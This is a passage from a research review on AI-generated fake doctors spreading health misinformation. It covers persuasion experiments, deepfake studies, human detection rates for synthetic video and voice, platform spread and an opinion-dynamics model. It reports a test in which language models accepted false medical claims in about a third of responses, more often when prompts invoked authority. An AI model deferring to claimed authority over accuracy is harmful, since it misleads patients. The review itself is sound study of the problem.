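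Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the part about motivation in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam. Some students heard strong arguments with statistics, and others heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers said the recording was based on a report by either a high-school class or a commission under a Princeton professor. They also told half the students that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and the other half that it would take ten years.

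Students who would not have to take the examination relied mainly on the source. Averaged over strong and weak arguments, the professor's name raised their agreement by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with only about 0.1 among students who might have to take it. Strong arguments raised agreement more than weak ones did, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first group and 1.1 in the second.

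Titles may still sway people on questions about their own health, even though this evidence suggests they should count for little there. The students in the experiment could all tell a good argument about examinations from a bad one, but most people lack that ability when a video discusses blood pressure trials. Petty and colleagues did not vary ability in this experiment, but they expected that anything that reduces people's ability to think about a message would also push them onto the peripheral route.

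Chaiken (1980) proposed the other theory, the **heuristic-systematic model**, in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Systematic processing means working through the content of a message. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as that what experts say is usually true. The rule saves effort but causes some errors, so people should be more likely to rely on it when less depends on the answer.

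Chaiken's experiments varied how likeable the speaker was, not how expert. In the first, students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments, while the others responded to the speaker's likeability, though the contrast between the two groups was statistically weak. More relevant to fake doctors, students who thought the speaker was more expert tended to change their opinions more. This correlation was almost as strong among students who expected a discussion (0.25) as among the others (0.29), so even students who considered the arguments carefully may have taken the speaker's expertise into account. But students may instead have rated the speaker as more expert because they already agreed.

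In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) found that when a decision mattered to people and the evidence was ambiguous, people still thought about the arguments, but a credible source made their thoughts about those arguments more favourable.

### A worried viewer who cannot check

Together, these findings suggest how a viewer who is ill might respond to a fake doctor. A man in his seventies with high blood pressure, for example, might come across the video in which the invented surgeon Dr Claire Whitmore praises high blood pressure. He has good reason to care whether she is right, but to judge her argument he would have to know the studies she cites, most of which do not exist.

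He can form an opinion of the speaker, though. She has a surgeon's title, uses technical terms and never hesitates. Doctors have always known more than he has about blood pressure, so he concludes that she is probably right. After that, an invented trial sounds like something a surgeon would have read, and a story about a patient harmed by tablets sounds like a case from her own practice. By the end he may well feel that he has weighed a lot of evidence, when all of it came from the source he had already decided to trust.

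*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) argues that anxiety uses up the mental capacity people need to check a claim and makes them want a quick, definite answer. It also draws on a theory that people initially accept a statement in order to understand it, and that rejecting it takes a separate effort. A frightened or tired person may never make that effort. The study did not measure anxiety, so it did not test this explanation.

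Some experimental evidence suggests that people are worse at spotting falsehoods when they come from a respected source. Baydili and colleagues report an experiment in which Xie and Li showed AI-generated health news to 120 people. Participants found misleading items harder to detect when the source was authoritative and easier when it had little authority.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion may not protect a viewer from this effect. Baydili and colleagues also describe a test in which Omar and colleagues gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted incorrect medical information in 31.7% of their responses to neutrally worded prompts and in 34.6% when the prompt appealed to an authority. The increase is small, but appeals to authority also make people more likely to believe a claim.

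### Why borrowing works

Trusting a doctor's title makes sense as long as most people who use it have earned it. Suppose that real doctors are right about blood pressure 95% of the time, and that fake ones, who say whatever sells, are right 30% of the time. If every apparent doctor in a viewer's feed is real, believing them gives the right answer 95% of the time. If one in ten is fake, that falls to 88.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%), and if half are fake, it falls to 62.5%. Because the real and fake doctors look the same, the viewer has no easy way to notice that the title has become less reliable.

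Real doctors are reliable only partly because of their medical training. A doctor who gives dangerous advice in public can lose their licence, reputation and patients, and the people harmed can sue. These risks encourage doctors to stay within what they know, and patients benefit without having to think about it. The risks do not stop every doctor, although the one behind "Dr. Kim Bado" avoided them by using a pseudonym.

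An operator who invents a doctor has no licence to lose. If a platform closes the account, the operator loses the account's followers but can start again with another face. If the operator deepfakes a real doctor, that doctor bears the consequences instead.

*Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility* describes an experiment in which doctors marked medical claims as true or false. Participants saw each doctor's years of experience and average patient rating, and the rating affected how persuasive the doctor was more than the experience did. Someone who creates a fake doctor can invent both numbers as easily as a title.

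### A chatbot, an article and a forum

The way a health claim is presented can also suggest expertise. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero showed 405 people in Poland screenshots of four short health texts. One group saw them as online articles, another as answers from ChatGPT and another as posts on a discussion forum. Two texts were true, one about foot baths for fever and one saying that vitamin C does not prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted drinking one's own urine and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

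| Format | True texts | False texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot answer | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format did not significantly change how much people believed the true texts, but they believed the false ones least as articles and most as forum posts. Discernment, the gap between belief in true and false texts, was therefore about half as large for the chatbot as for the article, and smaller still for the forum.

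The experiment cannot separate the effect of the conversational form from the effect of an implied credential, and it did not test a named doctor. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero lean towards the explanation that people let their guard down in a conversation. But the forum posts also carried a username that hinted at health expertise, and the researchers think some participants may have believed physicians wrote them. The article also had a photograph, which the chatbot answer lacked.

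Most participants were students, 80% were women and the average age was under 29, so they differed from the older viewers many fake doctors address. Frequent chatbot users were no more inclined to believe the chatbot's answers than people who rarely used chatbots. The participants were not gullible, since even on the forum they rated the false texts below the middle of the scale on average. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite an analysis of studies with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. Rejecting true information can be as dangerous for a patient as believing a fake.

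### Audiences that trust someone else

About a third of American adults turn to social media for health information at least some of the time, according to the Pew Research Center figure that Simmonds and colleagues cite. The figure measures use, and someone can watch health videos every day without trusting them more than a doctor.

Experiments compare sources more directly. In one that Simmonds and colleagues include, 272 Americans read comments about vaccination on a website and found a medical doctor more credible than a student of English literature. In another, which Baydili and colleagues describe, 543 people read corrections of health misinformation. The corrections worked better when they seemed to come from a government health authority than from a chatbot or an unnamed source, because people found the authority more credible. Impostors can still exploit a good deal of trust in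 official medicine, at least among the people who take part in such studies.

That trust makes less difference when a claim contradicts what people already believe. Kumkale and colleagues found that its effect (*d*) was 0.24 to 0.33 for people who already had an opinion, against 0.75 for people with neither an opinion nor much knowledge. Hovland and Weiss found something similar when they asked students whether an author's conclusion followed from the facts. Among students who already agreed with the article, 71.7% said yes if the source was trusted and 51.2% if it was not. Among students who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%, so a trusted source did about as well with them as an untrusted source did with students who already agreed.

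A fake doctor is therefore more likely to give a reason to someone who already wants to stop taking their tablets than to persuade a contented patient to stop. This could matter a great deal, because one apparent surgeon's approval may be enough to make a wavering patient stop.

Credibility also depends on who is judging. When Hovland and Weiss sorted their results by each student's own opinion of the source instead of the class's, they got much the same pattern, 22.5% against 8.4%. An audience that distrusts hospitals and health agencies could trust an official spokesperson as little as the students trusted *Pravda*. A dissident doctor persona avoids this problem. The title still suggests expertise, and the break with colleagues suggests honesty, because the doctor seems to be saying something the profession would prefer to hide. Dr Whitmore, for example, keeps a surgeon's authority while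 turning viewers against other doctors with stories about patients harmed by their own doctors' advice.

It is reasonable to guess that people who already doubt their doctors find a dissident doctor more persuasive than an ordinary one, but the experiments in Simmonds and colleagues' review do not settle this. The closest of them suggests the opposite for the general public. Sharon and colleagues had 694 Americans read answers about vaccination from health professionals and from parents or other ordinary users. People trusted the professionals more, but a medical title added less trust when the speaker opposed vaccination than when the speaker favoured it. However, a recommendation system can find the people who already doubt their doctors, so the operator of a fake doctor does not need to persuade the average viewer.

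## What a synthetic video adds, and whether viewers can tell

An operator could borrow a doctor's authority in text alone by writing "a cardiologist warns" above a paragraph. A video adds a face, a voice and a consulting room, and communication researchers have two explanations for why these might make a false claim more believable.

### Why seeing feels like proof

The **realism heuristic** is the habit of trusting something because it looks and sounds like real life. The communication researcher Shyam Sundar described it in 2008. Like the rule of thumb that experts are usually right, it saves people the effort of judging an argument.

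Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, link the habit to people's use of pictures as evidence. A photograph seems to prove that something happened, because a camera had to be there. Someone who reads that a Dr Jones has warned against cold water must decide whether to believe the writer, but a viewer who watches Dr Jones give the warning feels like a witness and may never wonder who made the video.

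Communication researcher Timothy Levine's **truth-default theory** holds that people assume others are honest until something prompts doubt, such as an implausible claim, an obvious motive for lying, or lips that do not match the words. A good fake contains few such prompts, but a poor one may contain more than a written post would, so the theory does not predict that video always helps a deceiver.

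### A fake doctor on cold water and cancer

Lee and Hameleers tested a fake doctor online in May 2021 with 308 American Facebook users. One group saw a post from an invented outlet, Medical News, which claimed that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. The post attributed the claim to a fictitious Dr Sarah Jones of the World Health Organization. Another group saw a post from the same outlet with a 38-second video interview in which Dr Jones made much the same argument. The researchers made the video by filming an assistant and replacing her face with that of a real doctor from a YouTube video. A control group saw an accurate post about a meteor shower.

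Participants then rated three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One was that cold drinks after meals can cause diseases such as cancer, and the other two were about cold water and digestion. The average rating measured false belief.

| Group | People | Average false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Meteor shower (control) | 100 | 2.41 |
| False claim as text | 105 | 2.63 |
| False claim as deepfake | 103 | 3.10 |

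The deepfake group finished about 0.27 standard deviations above the text group and 0.40 above the control group. These effects are modest, and even the deepfake group leaned towards disagreeing with the statements. The text group did not differ significantly from the control group, although its post quoted a doctor from the World Health Organization.

The gap between the deepfake and the text was only just significant when the researchers adjusted for false beliefs about cancer that participants already held (p = 0.048, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the format made no difference). Without that adjustment, it was not significant (p = 0.122). The gap between the deepfake and the control group was significant either way.

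The researchers also asked the text and deepfake groups how willing they were to check the claim. The two groups gave the same average answer, 4.68 out of 7, but this conceals a difference between people who cared about cancer prevention and people who did not:

| How relevant participants found cancer prevention | Willingness to check the text | Willingness to check the deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.96 | 4.62 |
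| High | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Among people who read the text, those who cared more about the topic were much more willing to check it, but among people who watched the deepfake, caring more made almost no difference. Lee and Hameleers conclude that the deepfake discouraged fact-checking among the people who cared most about the issue. The table also shows that people who cared little were more willing to check the video than the text.

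The deepfake misled people who described themselves as careful the most. Participants rated how well statements such as "I always verify information by using different sources" applied to them. Among those who scored high, average false belief was 2.51 after the text and 3.41 after the deepfake. Among those who scored low, it was 2.74 and 2.80, hardly any difference. Lee and Hameleers suggest that some people mainly want to feel objective, and that footage of an expert gives them something that looks like evidence. The scale relies on self-description, so it may not identify the people who really do check.

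Both patterns were only just significant (p = 0.04), in a sample the researchers call limited. The experiment is also more informative about video than about AI, because no group watched an ordinary recording of an actor playing Dr Jones, who might have been just as convincing. Participants rated no true claims, so the results cannot show whether they became better or worse at telling true claims from false ones.

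Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 Americans a seven-minute educational video about viruses. Some saw the original presenter, and others saw versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Flaws in the synthetic versions made the message less credible, but viewers learned roughly as much from them as from the original. The researchers made these versions in 2023, and newer tools leave fewer noticeable flaws.

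### How many fakes people catch

A test of detection needs both the hit rate, which is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real videos that they call fake. As with discernment, the difference between the two is more informative than either alone.

The closest test to a talking fake doctor is *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which used seven recent video generators to make clips of one person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged five-second silent clips from this collection and two collections of older deepfakes. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader public in November 2025. It showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney.

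| What people judged | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent synthetic speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 29 |
| Older deepfakes, CelebDF++ (same study) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 50 |
| Older deepfakes, DeepSpeak v2 (same study) | 69.8% | 27.2% | 43 |
| Recent everyday scenes (Xue and colleagues) | 61.5% | 36.6% | 25 |

Xue's participants caught more of the recent fakes than Shykula's did, but they were also more likely to call real clips fake. The two groups were about equally able to tell real clips from fakes, and both did much worse than people had with older deepfakes.

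Detection rates for recent speakers also varied widely between generators. People correctly identified as fake about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, a freely available model, made from a single frame of real footage. The same people called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they found LTX's clips hardly more suspicious than genuine ones. One such clip took about three minutes to generate on a single high-end chip.

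People caught about 35% of the clips that the three freely available models made from a real frame, which is similar to how an operator makes a doctor deepfake from a conference talk. They caught about 47% of the clips those models made from a written description, which is closer to how someone would create an invented doctor. They caught about 65% of the clips that four commercial services made from descriptions. The test did not include commercial clips made from a real frame, so it doesn't show whether those are harder to spot.

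Detecting fakes at these rates would not help a viewer much. Suppose that 10 of the 100 doctor videos in someone's feed are fake, and that the viewer does as well as Shykula's volunteers. The viewer would catch about five of the fakes but also call about 22 real doctors fake, so only about one in five of the videos they flagged would be fake.

Other viewers may not be able to help either. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a study of audiovisual deepfakes, collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos. Participants rarely called authentic videos fake but missed many manipulated ones, and combining their judgements could not identify the fakes that most of them had missed. A comment section full of people who believe a video is therefore weak evidence that it is real.

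### Looking for fakes and scrolling past them

Participants in all these tests knew that some of the videos might be fake. Truth-default theory suggests that this matters because it gives people a reason for doubt in advance. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 40 people first watched clips to understand them, and later watched clips to decide which were AI-made. When they knew a video might be AI-made, they searched it for flaws. People scrolling through health videos are probably not doing that, so the hit rate in everyday viewing may be lower than in the tests. But fake doctors online talk for minutes, while the test clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so everyday viewers have more chances to notice a mistake.

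Many people overrate their ability to spot AI-generated videos. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* found that 71% of 1,000 American adults polled had at least some confidence that they could recognise them. In Xue and colleagues' test, run the same month, participants predicted their scores accurately on average, but the lowest-scoring quarter expected to classify 59% of the clips correctly and managed only 45%. Older participants did worse than younger ones but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower, which is worrying because so many fake doctors address older viewers.

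*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports a test in which 24 people decided whether a video really showed the person it named, as viewers might with a doctor they know from television. They accepted about 27% of the manipulated clips as genuine and rejected about 12% of the genuine ones. These results are better than those in the larger tests, but the task was different and the sample was tiny.

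An impressive source can make a fake harder to detect, as Xie and Li found in *Fake News Has a New Author, Can You Spot the Lie?* (2026), the health-news experiment mentioned in the previous section. Baydili and colleagues add that emotional tone and the channel that carried the news also made a difference. An operator who adds a medical title to persuade viewers may therefore also make the fake harder to notice. But the experiment tested news items, and a talking doctor might have a different effect.

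### Cloned voices

People do not seem to be much better at recognising synthetic voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that a large share of earlier studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one of them, participants who heard a clone of the voice of a university professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. Knowing a doctor's voice may therefore give patients little protection.

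Listeners can also believe a voice belongs to a particular person without being sure that it is human. In a study by Barrington and colleagues, cited in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), participants identified AI-generated voices as such about 60% of the time, but judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time. The second figure matters more to someone trying to impersonate a particular doctor.

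Even trained listeners miss many synthetic voices. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners caught 94% of the English sentences made with an older system, YourTTS, but only 65% of those made with ElevenLabs, a current commercial service. In Czech, the language of their casework, the figures were 84% and 63%. One examiner never mistook a genuine Czech sentence for a synthetic one, but missed most of the fully synthetic ElevenLabs sentences.

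### Knowing that it is fake

Someone who spots a deepfake may still be influenced by it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video in which a fictional official seemed to admit to taking a bribe. In the first of three experiments, 75 people were warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake, while 100 others saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Participants rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The average was 0.87 in the warned group and −0.40 in the other group, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations.

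Even participants who believed the warning and knew the video was fake relied on what the official said in it. The researchers caution that some may have treated the video as part of the story they were asked to judge, since the official was fictional anyway.

This problem could be worse for fake health videos than for fake confessions. A confession is worthless as evidence once people know that the speaker never made it. But whether cold water causes cancer does not depend on whether Dr Jones exists, so a viewer who recognises the fake might still wonder whether the claim is true. None of these experiments tested this.

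A deepfake may also change viewers' opinion of the person shown more than their belief in the claim. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Hameleers and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands watched real or manipulated videos of a politician from their own country. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real videos, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. They did not adopt the views expressed in the deepfakes, and the damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

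If doctors are affected in the same way, a viewer could reject a fake cure and still think less of the doctor whose face the seller used. The damage might be smaller, though, because the politicians seemed to voice extreme opinions, while a deepfaked doctor usually recommends a supplement.

### Does the video or the title do most of the work?

Experts on AI disinformation rate AI-generated text as a greater threat than video in health. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 54 experts to rate threats from 1 to 7. Across politics, health, finance and social life together, video came first with an average of 6.19. In health alone, text came first with 5.80, ahead of video and images (both 5.13) and audio (5.02).

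The ranking for health is uncertain because the margins of error overlap and only 11.9% of the people contacted replied. The survey also measured experts' opinions rather than harm. Loth and colleagues suggest that the experts were thinking about reach, since most health misinformation is written, including made-up studies and chatbot advice.

That would reconcile the survey with the cold-water experiment, which compared the effects of seeing one text and seeing one video. A text that misleads half as large a share of its audience as a video does the same harm if twice as many people see it. The experts rated formats, not speakers, so their answers do not show how much a doctor's title contributes to either format's effect.

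The experiments suggest that a video and an expert's title each add a little. In Simmonds and colleagues' review, an expert on social media was about 0.20 standard deviations more persuasive than an ordinary user. In Lee and Hameleers' experiment, video added about 0.27 to a claim already attributed to a doctor. The two figures come from different topics and audiences, so the small difference between them is not evidence that video matters more.

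A title may add more credibility on video than in print, because text can only state that Dr Jones is a doctor, whereas a video can show her in a white coat, confidently answering an interviewer's questions. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* offers indirect support for the idea that credentials matter within a video. Its participants watched a deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and gave higher ratings of guilt when the researchers had presented the witness as highly credible.

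An experiment could separate the two by giving the same false script to four groups. Two would read it, attributed to either a doctor or an ordinary person, and two would watch a synthetic video of one or the other speaking it. The invented averages below show how the results would distinguish two explanations:

| Explanation | Ordinary person, text | Doctor, text | Ordinary person, video | Doctor, video |
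|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and video add separately | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Title works mainly on video | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

In the first row, the doctor raises false belief by 0.2 in both text and video. In the second, the doctor raises it by 0.1 in text and 0.7 on video, so the title and the video each have little effect alone.

The experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 215 people in each of two groups, roughly twice as many as Lee and Hameleers had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between the groups. For the same chance of detecting that a title adds 0.27 standard deviations more on video than in text, they need about 430 people in each of four groups, or 1,720 in all.

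A fifth group could watch a real actor speak the doctor's lines, which would show whether using AI changes the effect. The researchers could also include true health claims to measure how well participants tell true claims from false ones. They could wait until the end to ask whether participants thought the video was synthetic, because asking earlier would prompt doubts that viewers at home may never have.

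## How false health claims spread, and what a false title does to their influence

The experiments described so far measure how much a claim affects each person who reads or watches it. A claim's influence on a whole population also depends on how many people come across it:

total influence = number of people exposed × average effect per person

A less persuasive claim can do more damage than a more persuasive one if it reaches enough people. For example, if a story about microchips in vaccines makes each of its million readers 2 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated, the expected loss is 20,000 vaccinations. A milder story that lowers that likelihood by only 0.2 points but reaches 50 million people would lead to an expected loss of 100,000.

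### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Those numbers are invented, but Allen, Watts and Rand made the same calculation with real data about COVID-19 vaccines in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). Their experiments measured how much a total of 18,725 participants intended to get vaccinated. They combined the results with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected about 233 million American Facebook users.

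Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view, but unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times as much total effect because far more people saw them. MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where Allen did this research, mainly blames misleading stories from mainstream news outlets. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the example of a factual article about a healthy young person who died after receiving the vaccine. Such an article can discourage readers from getting vaccinated without containing a false sentence, because it may make a rare event seem common.

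A fake doctor today may be both persuasive and widely seen. In the Facebook data, the most persuasive falsehoods had small audiences, but Instagram's recommendations have since given individual videos of invented doctors tens of millions of views. Allen and colleagues' estimate does not cover such videos, so it provides no comparison between their total influence and that of news stories.

The calculation can also go wrong if researchers measure the effect on the wrong people. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 are wavering about their treatment, and a fake doctor's video would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to abandon it, but everyone else only 1 point more likely. The average effect across the town is 1.9 points, so 100 views by randomly chosen residents would have a total effect of 190 points. If a recommendation system shows the video to the 100 waverers instead,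 the total is 1,000. An experiment on a cross-section of volunteers would miss most of that effect.

### Who sees false health claims

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) estimates how much misinformation people see. Its researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms, using keywords on health, climate, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. They drew 500 posts for each platform in each of four countries, weighting the selection by views so that the sample would reflect what people saw, not just what accounts posted. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000.

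Fact-checkers judged 25% of the relevant TikTok posts to be false or misleading, compared with 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube and 8% on Instagram. Health was the largest topic, with 43% of the false posts across all platforms. On TikTok, 24% of the false posts contained AI-made pictures or video, and 57% of those were about health. AI-made health misinformation therefore made up about 3.4% of the relevant TikTok posts (0.25 × 0.24 × 0.57) and, by the same calculation, 1.4% of those on YouTube.

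Fake doctors must account for less than that, because many AI-made health videos have no doctor in them. However, the fact-checkers had to recognise AI footage by eye and may have missed some. The shares also do not apply to TikTok as a whole, because half of the keywords were terms that often appear in misleading claims. The sample did include an invented AI doctor, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", who had a white coat and fake diplomas and claimed on YouTube that honey raises testosterone. The video had 61,700 views. The investigations described earlier found such characters by searching for them, whereas this one turned up in a random draw.

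The researchers also compared accounts that repeatedly posted false claims with credible ones. Per post and per follower, the unreliable accounts received about 11 times as many likes, comments and shares on YouTube and about twice as many on TikTok. They had fewer followers on TikTok, averaging 117,000 against 893,000 for the credible accounts.

What people search for makes an even bigger difference to what they see. Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, created 30 new TikTok accounts and used them to search for breast cancer information during a week in May 2026. The searches returned 9,020 videos, of which 7,199 were about cancer. An AI model labelled 21.8% of the cancer videos as possible misinformation, but the share depended heavily on the wording:

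| Type of search | Example | Searches about a symptom | Searches about treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical information | "core needle biopsy breast" | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' experiences | "breast cancer not alone" | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine or avoiding care | "avoid biopsy breast lump" | 54.1% | 53.5% |

For "natural ways to reduce breast lump", the share was 87 out of 94. People who ask for natural cures can be expected to find them, but some searches in the last row mentioned no remedy and only expressed reluctance to have medical care. A woman who is afraid of a biopsy may therefore see far more false claims than a woman who asks how a biopsy works.

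The model classified each video from one screenshot, and its labels matched human labels on 44 of 50 test items, so the percentages are approximate. Jamie and colleagues also note that they did not test searches by people with no particular leaning. Those people may matter most, since a credible source has the largest effect on people who have not yet formed an opinion.

### Whether a title brings a larger audience

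A medical title could increase the number of people who see a claim as well as its effect on each of them. *Creator Type, Content Format, and Engagement* (Ju, Ju and Witt, 2026) compared 250 highly liked TikTok videos about cancer, 62 of them from people who described themselves in their profiles as health professionals or trainees. After adjustment for followers and other differences, those 62 videos had about as many views as the others (a ratio of 0.90, with plausible values from 0.44 to 1.85), but viewers shared them about twice as often per view.

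The researchers did not check credentials, so an impostor would have counted as a professional. Because they studied only videos that were already popular, they also could not tell whether a title helps a video become popular.

Older evidence from Twitter suggests that appearing to be a medical expert may increase a user's influence. Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, analysed 7,720 accounts that posted about COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021. They identified "perceived experts" from signs of medical or scientific expertise in their profiles, without verifying their credentials. These users made up 9.8% of individual English-language users in the antivaccine community, but 20% of its 50 most central users by two measures. They were also more likely to receive likes and retweets than otherwise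 similar users.

Harris and colleagues expected a title to help opponents of vaccination more than supporters, because people may find a doctor who contradicts the profession surprising and therefore persuasive. They found no significant difference between the two communities. This is some evidence against a special advantage for dissident doctors, although likes and retweets do not measure belief.

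Outside experiments, the effect of a professional title is hard to separate from the effect of the style that comes with it. In *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation*, Zarei, Christensen and colleagues (2025) examined 152 health-advice videos, which they found by starting from well-known spreaders of vaccine misinformation and following the platforms' recommendations. Someone claimed a professional title in 55% of the videos. Of those, 51% used frightening or urgent language, compared with 19% of the rest, and 68% cited studies, compared with 29%. If videos in which someone claims a title spread further, the frightening or urgent language or the citations could be the reason.

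### Adding "Dr." to a name

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, tested how a title affects trust by changing only the sender's display name. They showed medical posts in the style of X to 180 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The sender's name appeared with no title, with "Dr." or with "MD". Participants rated their trust in the statement on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the post.

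Both titles made the post significantly more credible than no title, and their effects were about equal (p = 0.95 for the difference). The title accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much people's ratings changed. Li and colleagues also varied the sender's gender, whether there was a link to scientific support and whether the profile text described a relevant medical background, but none of these had a significant effect.

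The experiment was small and may have missed modest effects, so it does not prove that readers ignore links or profiles. If the pattern holds, it helps impostors, because anyone can type the one cue that worked into a display name. The link, which would have let a careful reader check the claim, had no detectable effect.

### From one post to a whole network

To estimate what a title does over time, Li and colleagues used a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974:

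x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs at step t, where 0 means no trust in a statement and 1 means full trust. W is a table of weights, where w<sub>ij</sub> is how much person i trusts person j, and each row adds up to 1. At every step, each person's new belief is a weighted average of their own belief and the beliefs of the people they follow. Experts in the model always have a belief of 1.

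For one reader and one post, the rule becomes:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × sender's belief

Li and colleagues knew each participant's belief before and after the post and assumed the sender's belief was 1, so they could solve for w. The average w was 0.183 for a sender with the title "Dr." and 0.003 for a sender without a title.

Participants' average initial belief was 0.54. A post from a titled sender raises it to 0.817 × 0.54 + 0.183 × 1 = 0.62, while a post from an untitled sender leaves it practically unchanged at 0.997 × 0.54 + 0.003 × 1 = 0.54. The difference of 0.08 is about 0.29 standard deviations of the initial beliefs, not far from the 0.20 for experts in Simmonds and colleagues' review.

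Li and colleagues prove that if every user is connected to an expert, directly or through other people, everyone eventually agrees with the experts. Greater trust in experts makes this happen sooner. They also simulated 1,500 users, 100 of them experts. When the connections were random, agreement took 2,023 steps if no expert displayed a title and 763 steps if 20% of the experts did. In networks where a few users have most of the connections, the results varied so much between runs that the benefit was unclear.

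### Adding an impostor

These results apply when everyone who never changes position holds the same, correct opinion. The following illustration, which is not from Li and colleagues' paper, adds an impostor who always contradicts the real doctor. A user gives weight *b* to the doctor, whose opinion is 1, and weight *c* to the impostor, whose opinion is 0. The user's belief then changes as follows:

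x(t+1) = (1 − b − c) × x(t) + b × 1 + c × 0

The belief settles at x = b/(b + c), where the new value equals the old one, whatever the user's starting belief.

| Situation | *b* (doctor) | *c* (impostor) | Belief in the true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both display a title | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.50 |
| The impostor posts half as much | 0.183 | 0.0915 | 0.67 |
| The impostor loses the title | 0.183 | 0.003 | 0.98 |
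| Only the impostor displays a title | 0.003 | 0.183 | 0.02 |

In this model, removing the impostor's title reduces their influence much more than halving the number of posts. An impostor who kept the title would have to post about 98% less to have as little influence as one who lost it. The last row shows the risk when real doctors post without a title, as many do on personal accounts.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they simulated malicious users, such as bots, who promoted the opposite of the experts' opinion. Preventing these users from posing as experts, for example by verifying accounts that display a title, mattered more than reducing their number through moderation. The paper gives no figures for this simulation, so only the direction of the two results can be compared.

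The conclusion depends heavily on giving untitled senders a weight of 0.003, at which they persuade almost nobody. If the weight were 0.05, an impostor without a title would leave the user's belief at 0.79, not 0.98. If it were half the weight of a titled sender, removing the title would have the same effect as halving the number of posts. The small gap between experts and ordinary users in that review suggests that 0.003 is too low.

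### How far to trust the model

Most participants (69%) were in their twenties, while many fake doctors address people over 60, for whom the weights could be quite different. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and recommend a larger one with a more varied sample.

The researchers also estimated the weights from a single exposure and assumed that every later post has the same weight. Under that assumption, ten posts from the same titled sender would raise belief from 0.54 to 0.94, and anyone who followed a doctor for two weeks would believe almost everything the doctor posted. Real audiences are more resistant. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports three studies of COVID-19 vaccine news in which neither single nor multiple exposures to false headlines reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated. Those researchers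 suggest that most participants may already have made up their minds. People also forget, which the model does not account for.

Experts also disagree at times. If a user trusts ten real doctors equally and one of them rejects the consensus, the formula gives a belief of 0.90 even without an impostor. The antivaccine accounts that Harris and colleagues studied suggest that such disagreement is common enough to matter, although some of the account owners may not have had the credentials they displayed.

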